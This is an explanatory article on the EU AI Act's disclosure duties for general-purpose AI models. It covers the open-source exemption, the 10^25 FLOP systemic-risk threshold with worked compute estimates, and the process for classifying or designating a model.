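# Transparency duties for open-weight and closed AI models, and the EU AI Act's heavier tier for systemic risk

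## Open and closed models, and what the AI Act asks developers to disclose

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, tools for screening job applications and medical devices that use AI. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which many firms can build into their products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are typical examples. Whoever places such a model on the EU market under their own name is its provider, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based.

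Chapter V of the AI Act requires providers to make various disclosures, most of them to parties other than the public. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The exemption does not apply to models classed as posing systemic risk, whose providers also have further safety duties. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

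### Weights, training compute and kinds of release

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train a language model, a program feeds it text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous amount of data. The weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the file, a description of the architecture (how the numbers fit together) and enough hardware can run the model or train it further without asking its developer.

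Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. AI chips do trillions of these every second. Compute grows roughly in line with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so it is a rough measure of the size of a training effort. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters (in practice, weights) and a large training set. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. This is only an indicator. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose.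 The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists that threshold as under review.

An AI model is closed when its developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Outsiders reach it through a product such as a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and receive answers. Outsiders see little beyond the inputs and outputs. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model by training it a little further on the customers' own data, but this happens on the developer's machines and the customers never hold the weights.

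An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can run it on their own hardware, study its internals, adapt it to a new purpose, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't see any of this and can't get the weights back. But outsiders can learn very little from the weights about which books and websites the developer used for training, what it tested for, or what the tests found. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

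"Open-source" is narrower than "open-weight" in the Act. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A model with published weights and a research-only licence is therefore open-weight but not open-source. The provider does not have to publish training data, training code or test results for the model to count as open-source.

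The way a developer releases a model hardly affects whether the rules apply. The Commission treats a download from a public repository, access through an API and a chatbot on a website all as ways of placing a model on the market. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. A developer can avoid the rules by excluding the EU market in clear terms. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that firm becomes the model's provider.

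### Three audiences

Disclosure under Chapter V goes to the regulator, to downstream providers and to the public, and they get very different things.

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces Chapter V. National authorities that need a model's documentation for their own supervision can ask the AI Office to request it, according to the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they obtain confidential, including trade secrets.

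Downstream providers are firms that build an AI system on someone else's model, such as a company that sells software for sorting insurance claims and runs it on a language model it did not train. The company needs to know what the model is bad at, how much text it can take in at once and what the licence permits, partly to make the product work and partly to meet its own obligations under the Act. It gets this information directly from the model's provider. Since 31 July 2026, it has also been able to complain to the European Commission if the information never arrives. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) takes complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 and requires complainants to identify themselves and explain why they qualify as downstream providers.

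The public, meaning everyone else, is entitled to one document, a summary of the training content. This group includes academic researchers, journalists, and novelists who wonder whether their books are in the training data.

In its guidelines, the Commission reasonably calls the documentation for the regulator and downstream firms "transparency measures", but a provider can comply fully without any outside researcher seeing that documentation.

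### The lower tier of duties

Article 53(1) has four points, (a) to (d), in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They bind every provider of a general-purpose model unless an exemption applies.

Under point (a), the provider must write technical documentation and keep it current, but only has to hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, scaled to the model's size and risk profile. The list, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, begins with a general description of the model: its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) also covers how the provider obtained and selected its data, what it did to detect unsuitable sources and biases, how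 much compute and time the training took, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the compute. The documentation must also include the results of the model's evaluations. Models with systemic risk need an extra section, which starts with a detailed description of evaluation strategies and their results.

Point (b) requires providers to make documentation available to firms that intend to build on the model, without waiting for a request and subject to the protection of trade secrets. The documentation should give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which overlap heavily with the descriptive half of Annex XI. They include details that engineers need, such as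 how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, which software versions it works with, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools and infrastructure that integration requires. Providers must also describe the data, including its type, provenance and curation methods.

The documentation for regulators covers compute, training time, energy use and evaluation results, but the documentation for downstream firms does not. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider too, with duties limited to the modification, if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Yet Annex XII gives downstream firms no right to know the original model's compute. For modifiers who can neither learn nor estimate that figure, the Commission offers a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original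 model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. It thinks few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

Point (c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law allows text and data mining of works the miner can lawfully access, but rights holders can opt out by reserving their rights. The policy must cover finding and respecting those reservations, with state-of-the-art technology where necessary. Point (c) does not require providers to publish the policy.

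Point (d) is the only duty in Article 53 that requires disclosure to the public. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, following the AI Office's template.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The AI Office can contact this representative about compliance. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, a guide from the compliance vendor The Art of Service, the representative must check that the Annex XI documentation exists and keep a copy available to the authorities for ten years after the model's release. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

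The AI Act's open-source exemption removes the documentation duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) and the duty to appoint an authorised representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data under points (c) and (d), because publishing a model's weights does not disclose what data it was trained on or how the provider complies with copyright law. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

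### The upper tier

Providers of models with systemic risk owe everything in Articles 53 and 54, whatever the licence, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that they will. Article 55 then adds four duties, which appear in full in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated text:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
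- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, from development through to use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on adequately secure against attack.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, mitigate risks, keep the models secure, and report incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It does not require them to publish any of this, so the only document they must make public is still the summary of training content.

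The two questions, whether a model is open-source in the Act's sense and whether it poses systemic risk, give four cases:

| | Below the systemic-risk line | Posing systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-source in the Act's sense** | Copyright policy; public training-content summary | Technical documentation for the regulator; documentation for downstream providers; copyright policy; public training-content summary; authorised representative if outside the EU; notification; the four Article 55 duties |
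| **Not open-source** (closed models, and open-weight models whose terms fall short) | Technical documentation for the regulator; documentation for downstream providers; copyright policy; public training-content summary; authorised representative if outside the EU | The same as for open-source models posing systemic risk |

The open-source row matches the checklist in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide to the guidelines by the law firm Slaughter and May (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Openness makes a difference only in the left-hand column. A closed model and an open-weight model with a restrictive licence are in the same row, although outsiders can do far more with the open-weight model.

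### When the duties apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, is in the Act's separate chapter on penalties and applies only from 2 August 2026. The Commission could not enforce Chapter V during the first year, but providers still had to comply. The AI Office promised to treat signatories of its Code of Practice who had not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith.

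That year ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documentation, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain these models, and a provider that can no longer find out what went into an old model may disclose and justify the gap. Under the guidelines, anything the same provider later develops from the large training run that gave a model its general abilities counts as the same model. A version released in 2026 on a 2024 base would therefore seem to share the 2027 deadline.

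### The standing of the guidelines and the Code

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that reads the law differently can expect the Commission to dispute its reading, though the provider might eventually win in court.

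The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a separate document that independent experts drew up, and signing it is voluntary. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is for those with systemic-risk models. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. (A near-namesake, the code on transparency of AI-generated content, is about labelling chatbots' and image generators' output under Article 50.)

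For providers that sign the Code, the Commission will focus on checking whether they keep to it, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for that chapter. Providers that do not sign must show compliance some other way, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the Code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. All providers must use the template for the training-content summary, whether or not they sign.

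Signatories to the Code do not get a presumption of conformity, under which the law assumes a developer complies unless someone shows otherwise. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), that presumption comes only from following a European harmonised standard, a technical standard issued by the EU's recognised standards bodies. The Code is a stopgap until one exists.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. It does not change Articles 51 to 55. Its one change to Article 56, on codes of practice, is in paragraph 6, where it removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and so make it generally valid across the EU. Paragraph 99 of the 2025 guidelines still describes that power and is out of date.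 The lawmakers' reason, in recital 41, is that codes have "limited legal effect" and so don't need formal approval. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. For systemic-risk models, the recital cites Article 54(2) on this point, evidently a slip for 55(2), since 54(2) is about authorised representatives.

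## When an open licence excuses a developer from documentation

A developer decides for itself whether its model meets the conditions for the open-source exemption, and if it thinks so, it doesn't write the documentation. It does not have to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page listing what providers should file with the AI Office, includes systemic-risk notifications and incident reports but not claims to the exemption. A developer that wrongly decides that its model qualifies has owed the documentation all along, and since August 2026 the AI Office can fine it for not having written it.

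Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act set the conditions, and section 4 of the Commission's guidelines (paragraphs 72 to 92) explains how the Commission interprets them. The licence must be free and open-source, the developer must not make people pay for the model, and the weights and certain information about the model must be public. A model that poses systemic risk cannot qualify. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, lawmakers did not think transparency and an open-source licence were reason enough to exempt such a model from the duties.

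The Commission approved the content of the guidelines as a draft on 18 July 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary by a legal observatory at the University of Trento, gives November 2025 as their enactment date but describes the same open-source conditions. In May 2026 the European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offered the text in all 24 official languages and listed no revision.

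### The licence

A licence that withholds any one of the four rights (access, use, modification and redistribution) earns no exemption.

The European Commission defines access as anyone interested being able to obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify who its users are as a safety measure, as long as it doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin. The Commission defines use as the developer not invoking its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model or charge them for it. The licence may require people to credit the developer and to pass the model on only under the same or comparable terms. Without such a sharing term, people who receive the model can change it and sell their version under proprietary terms.

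The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a restriction that starts above a certain number of users, such as a duty to get an additional licence once monthly active users pass a set figure;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The Commission's guidelines leave some doubt about which safety restrictions an open licence can contain. Paragraph 80 allows no limits on use beyond crediting and sharing terms. Paragraph 84 allows terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, rest on objective criteria and don't unfairly target particular groups. Paragraph 84 has to be an exception to paragraph 80, or it would have no effect. The exception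 would presumably cover a clause against designing pathogens but not one against use by the developer's competitors. It is less clear whether long acceptable-use policies qualify. A ban on all medical use, harmless or not, looks hard to defend as proportionate, but the Commission gives no example of a safety term that goes too far.

### Payment in money and in data

A generous licence doesn't help if the developer makes people pay in some other way. Under recital 103 of the Act, the developer may not require money for access, use, modification or distribution, and the European Commission reads this to cover more than a price on the model. It treats all of the following as monetisation:

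- dual licensing, where academic use is free but commercial or large-scale use costs money;
- charging for support or other services that are bound up with the model or its security, and without which it would not work or people could not reach it;
- making people buy support, training or maintenance to get the model;
- hosting the model only on the developer's own platform, if users have to pay or the platform shows them paid advertisements.

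The hosting example is largely redundant, because a model that exists only on its developer's platform has no public weights and would fail anyway.

Personal data can count as payment too, although the Commission notes that it is not a commodity, since its protection is a fundamental right. If people can only get, use, modify or pass on the model by letting someone process their personal data, the Commission treats that like a charge, unless the processing serves only the security of the model and brings no commercial gain. This narrows the permission to verify users. A developer can ask for a name and an email address before a download to keep out people who have abused its models, but it loses the exemption if it also puts those addresses on a marketing list.

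A developer can keep the exemption while selling support, plug-ins, update systems and even a premium version of the model with advanced features, as long as nobody has to buy them and the free model stays usable. It can't, for example, charge for an update the model needs to keep working. Deals between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, don't count as monetisation.

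The Commission counts everything a developer builds from one large training run as a single model, so an open version and a closed premium version from the same run would be one model released on two sets of terms. In section 4, the Commission leaves open how the documentation exemption applies in that case. The sensible reading is that the developer owes documentation only for the closed version, but a developer cannot be sure of that.

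### What has to be public

What the developer publishes must be clear and specific enough for people to run the model, change it and pass it on. Uploading only the weights and a licence does not qualify.

According to the European Commission, the usage information must include at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and its limitations. It should also tell people what they need to build the model into a product, such as instructions, tools and infrastructure, and, where relevant, the right configuration for the intended uses.

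The developer must state the model's limitations, but the Commission doesn't ask it to support the statement with test results. Two sentences warning that the model sometimes invents facts and performs worse outside English might be enough.

### Four releases

A developer that publishes a mid-sized language model under the MIT licence meets the licence condition, because that licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. If the developer also publishes the architecture and usage information and doesn't charge people indirectly, it needs only the copyright policy and the training-content summary.

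A licence that is otherwise as permissive as the MIT licence does not qualify for the exemption if it requires companies with more than 500 million monthly users to get separate permission. Very few companies are that large, but user caps are on the Commission's list of disqualifying terms. If the permission costs money, the cap is also a form of dual licensing. Meta's Llama licences made this kind of cap well known, but their terms have varied between versions, so whether a release qualifies depends on the licence attached to it. The developer of a capped model owes documentation to every firm that wants to build on it, including firms that will never come near the cap. Those firms are entitled to more documentation than they would get with a model under the MIT licence.

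A research-only licence does not excuse a developer from documentation because it restricts use. If the developer also sells commercial licences, the release fails the monetisation test as well. Assuming that its release counts as placing the model on the market, a university lab that limits its model to research out of caution owes more documentation than if it had allowed any use, which gives it an incentive to drop the restriction.

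Many labs will owe no documentation because their models are too small. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised its threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP after its public consultation. Its earlier reference examples had included several smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent what the Act should cover. Research use is not itself an exemption, so a company that trains a much larger model and publishes it only for research still owes the full set of documents.

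A company can also publish its weights under a permissive licence and sell access to the same model on its own servers. It keeps the exemption because anyone can still download the model and run it without paying the company. Its hosting revenue does not matter, however large, because the Commission's test is whether people have to pay. The company would lose the exemption if the downloadable version only worked with a paid component.

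### What the exemption replaces

The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies waiving the documentation in Annexes XI and XII on the grounds that open-source models support research and innovation and provide transparency "through their open nature". To check how far that is true, the table compares, item by item, what an exempt developer has to publish with what the annexes would have required.

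| Information | Exempt developer must publish | Annex XI (regulator) | Annex XII (downstream firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Yes, since anyone can count them in the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes, in effect | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities and limitations | Yes | Partly, through evaluation results | Yes |
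| Instructions, tools and infrastructure for integration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Not expressly | No | Yes |
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Only what the training-content summary covers | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for unsuitable data and bias | No | Yes | No |
| Training process | No | Yes | No |
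| Evaluation results | No | Yes | No |
| Training compute and training time | No | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | No | Yes | No |

Downstream firms still do fairly well under the exemption. They get the weights, which neither annex would have given them, and most of what their engineers need. They can find the maximum input size by running the model. They mainly lose information about how the developer obtained and filtered its data, for which they have to rely on the public summary. They also lose documentation that the provider has to maintain. The European Commission expects providers to keep both sets of documentation current throughout a model's life, but its conditions for the exemption include no duty to update what the developer has published.

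The regulator loses much more. The AI Office can still request information, and it can evaluate a published model without the developer's help. But a developer that was never required to record its energy use, training time or checks for biased data may have no records to provide.

The exemption's conditions benefit the public, which would not have seen the annex documentation anyway. An exempt developer has to publish information about its model's architecture and limitations, which a closed model's provider can withhold from the public while still meeting its duties.

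The exemption lets a developer withhold its evaluation results, its compute and energy figures, the details of its training process and most details of how it handled its data. Access to the weights partly makes up for this, because outsiders with the hardware and expertise can run their own evaluations. But they won't learn what the developer knew at the time of release, and they can't work out the energy use or the data filtering rules from the weights.

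Training compute is the most awkward omission, because whether a developer qualifies for the exemption depends partly on it. For dense transformers, the common type of language model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, BioDiritto reproduces the Commission's approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the estimate C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes. Anyone can count P in a published model, but D isn't in the weights. If a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the 10^25 threshold. With 30 trillion tokens it gives 1.26 × 10^25, which is over. Two such models could look the same from outside, with one developer exempt and the other subject to all the duties in Articles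 53 to 55. Outsiders can't tell which is which unless the training-content summary or another source gives the number of tokens.

The exemption can also leave a gap in documentation when another firm modifies the model. If a firm retrains an exempt model using more than a third of the original compute and sells the result as a closed model, it has to document only its own modification. Nobody has to write the technical documentation for the original model, on which most of the new model's behaviour may depend.

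### Why the copyright policy and the training summary survive

Open releases get relief from transparency duties on the grounds that they are already transparent, but people on both sides of the open-source debate dispute this. In paragraph 75 of the guidelines, the European Commission concedes that an open release may reveal little about training data or copyright compliance.

An open licence does not excuse a developer from publishing a summary of the model's training content. This makes sense, because a newspaper that has reserved its rights against text and data mining can learn almost nothing from the model's weights about whether its articles were used to train it.

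This reason explains the copyright policy less well. The developer doesn't have to publish the policy, so outsiders learn no more about how the developer dealt with opt-outs when the duty is kept. A better reason is that the policy is mainly about finding and respecting rights holders' reservations, not about transparency, and publishing the weights is no substitute for that. Recital 104 fits this reading, since the exceptions it grants are from "transparency-related requirements".

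The Commission's reasoning in paragraph 75 could also extend further than the Act does. An open release doesn't reveal the developer's compute, energy use, evaluation results or bias checks either, but the Act drops the duty to document them. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, similarly describes the rules as a hybrid regime built on a minimalist idea of open source, which guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model.

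Exempt developers may still have some reporting to do. In paragraph 95 of its guidelines, the Commission expects any provider that doesn't follow the Code of Practice to report to the AI Office on how it complies with the Act, with no exception for open-source developers. An exempt developer's report would cover little more than its copyright policy and training-content summary.

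## How a model comes to be classed as posing systemic risk

An open licence exempts a developer from documentation duties only while its model is not classed as posing systemic risk. A model is put in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must calculate this figure themselves and notify the Commission when a model exceeds the threshold.

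### Capabilities at the frontier

Lawmakers meant the systemic-risk class for the most advanced models. Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products other firms build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

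A mediocre model can't meet this definition on its capabilities, however much harm it does. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or hallucination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

The European Commission expects the level of capability needed to meet the definition to rise as models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced at release can later drop out of that group. The 10^25 threshold stays the same unless the Commission amends it. As the frontier advances, more models will exceed the threshold without being close to the most advanced.

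Article 51(1)(a) refers to technical tools, indicators and benchmarks for measuring capabilities, which the Commission can specify in delegated acts (rules it adopts itself to fill in or update the details of a law). Until it does, compute is the only measurement that obliges a provider to notify, apart from a rule for firms that modify a systemic-risk model. The Commission's FAQ says it doesn't expect notification from providers whose models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, unless it has designated them.

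### Notification, often before the model exists

The two weeks for notifying the European Commission usually start when a provider learns that its model will meet the threshold, even if the model has not met it yet. Developers reserve their chips long before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission then, which can be months before there is a model to test.

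If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later training can push the total over. The notification must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider estimated it.

If a provider does not notify the Commission that its model has reached the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the date the model reached the threshold, so waiting does not postpone them.

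### What counts as training compute

The Commission uses two meanings of training compute. For the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. For the 10^25 test it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule is everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex to the guidelines gives examples:

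| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for training), including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
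| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Most of the exclusions follow from the general rule. Testing a model doesn't make it more capable, and neither does a failed experiment, even if the researchers learn from it. But the Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data.

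The exclusion for distillation is harder to reconcile with the rule, since a student model gets much of its ability from its parent. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and publishes a small model distilled from it using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The parent's training compute doesn't count towards the small model's total, which stays well under the threshold. The company would only have to add the compute the parent used to generate private training data.

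Still, the company couldn't be sure that its small model was outside the class. Everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run counts as a single model, and that rule might apply here, since the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. On a broad reading, the small model is a version of the large one and shares its classification. The Commission doesn't settle the point in its guidelines.

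### How to estimate it

Providers may choose their own method. The European Commission describes two, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

The Commission calculates about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one language model, based on 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At the same speed and utilisation, a developer would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

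The architecture method multiplies the number of passes the training data makes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For some dense transformers this reduces to the earlier formula, C ≈ 6PD. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. The formula leaves out some operations that increase with the length of the text the model takes in at once, but these are negligible in large models.

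The number of training tokens matters as much as the number of parameters in this formula. One model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold. Another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens would cross the systemic-risk threshold at about 46 billion parameters.

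Generating synthetic data can add more to a model's compute total than training on it does, because generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and the developer has to count the tokens it discards. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 3 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, generating all of them takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a model of the same size on the kept tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23. The same presumably applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well, though the Commission doesn't discuss it.

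The estimate may be off by up to 30% if it is the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission doesn't say how it would treat that case, but the duty to keep monitoring suggests that the provider must notify once it learns the real figure.

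### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024. On the commonly cited figures it has 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. Even if the estimate were 30% too high, the model would be far over.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is less straightforward because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network is split into blocks called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The commonly cited figures are 671 billion parameters in total, about 37 billion active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, so the formula uses 671 billion and gives 6.0 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

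But the Commission offers that formula only for some dense models. Its general rule is to count the operations in each pass, and a token uses no operations on an expert that it skips. So P should be the active parameters:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the threshold. The Commission's annex doesn't mention mixture-of-experts models, so this estimate applies its general rule, but it is hard to see how else to count. DeepSeek-V3 has far more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

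Both sums cover pre-training only. Llama is already over the threshold, so adding the rest of its training compute can't change the result. DeepSeek would have to use another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what pre-training took, to cross the threshold. Compute for any later versions it trains from the same base would count toward that amount, since the Commission would treat them as the same model.

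### Arguing that the model doesn't belong

A provider whose model is over the threshold can argue in its notification that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. Under paragraph 2 on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has to show that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it doesn't present systemic risks.

A provider's most promising argument against the presumption is that its model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission asks for benchmark results. If the model isn't finished, these may be forecasts, for example from scaling analyses that extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, how they processed the data, and which tools the model will use. It then compares the model with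 the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

The compliance deadline could help older models avoid classification. Llama 3.1 405B was on the market before August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply. If Meta notified then, the Commission would compare a 2024 model with the most advanced models of 2027, and Meta should have a strong case against classification despite the model's training compute.

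A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The provider can't rely on safeguards, whether planned or already in place, because the European Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. In its FAQ, the Commission says that mitigations leave a model with "(acceptable) systemic risk", and that a provider can contest the classification if the model would pose no systemic risk without mitigations.

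This is sensible, because if a filter against questions about weapons could take a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to keep the filter working. Providers can still count their safeguards towards the mitigation that Article 55 requires.

Filing arguments doesn't suspend any duties. The model was classed as posing systemic risk when it met the threshold, without any decision by the Commission, and it keeps that classification until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so if filing did suspend the duties, a provider with a weak case could put them off until the Commission rejected it.

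A provider that successfully argues its model should not be classed as posing systemic risk still owes the duties until the day the Commission informs it that its arguments are accepted. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. Before rejecting them, the Commission gives the provider a draft of the decision, access to its file and a chance to respond. The Commission says it may consider new information that the provider sends after the notification, because forecasts made before training may turn out wrong.

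After acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later.

### Designation

The Commission can class a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with much less than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models the threshold captures. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60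 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The copy on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute, in place of which the Commission may use estimates of training cost, training time or energy consumption. The types of input and output come next. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page reproduces the recital on designation, which also mentions the number of business and end users, how autonomous and scalable the model is, and the tools it can use.

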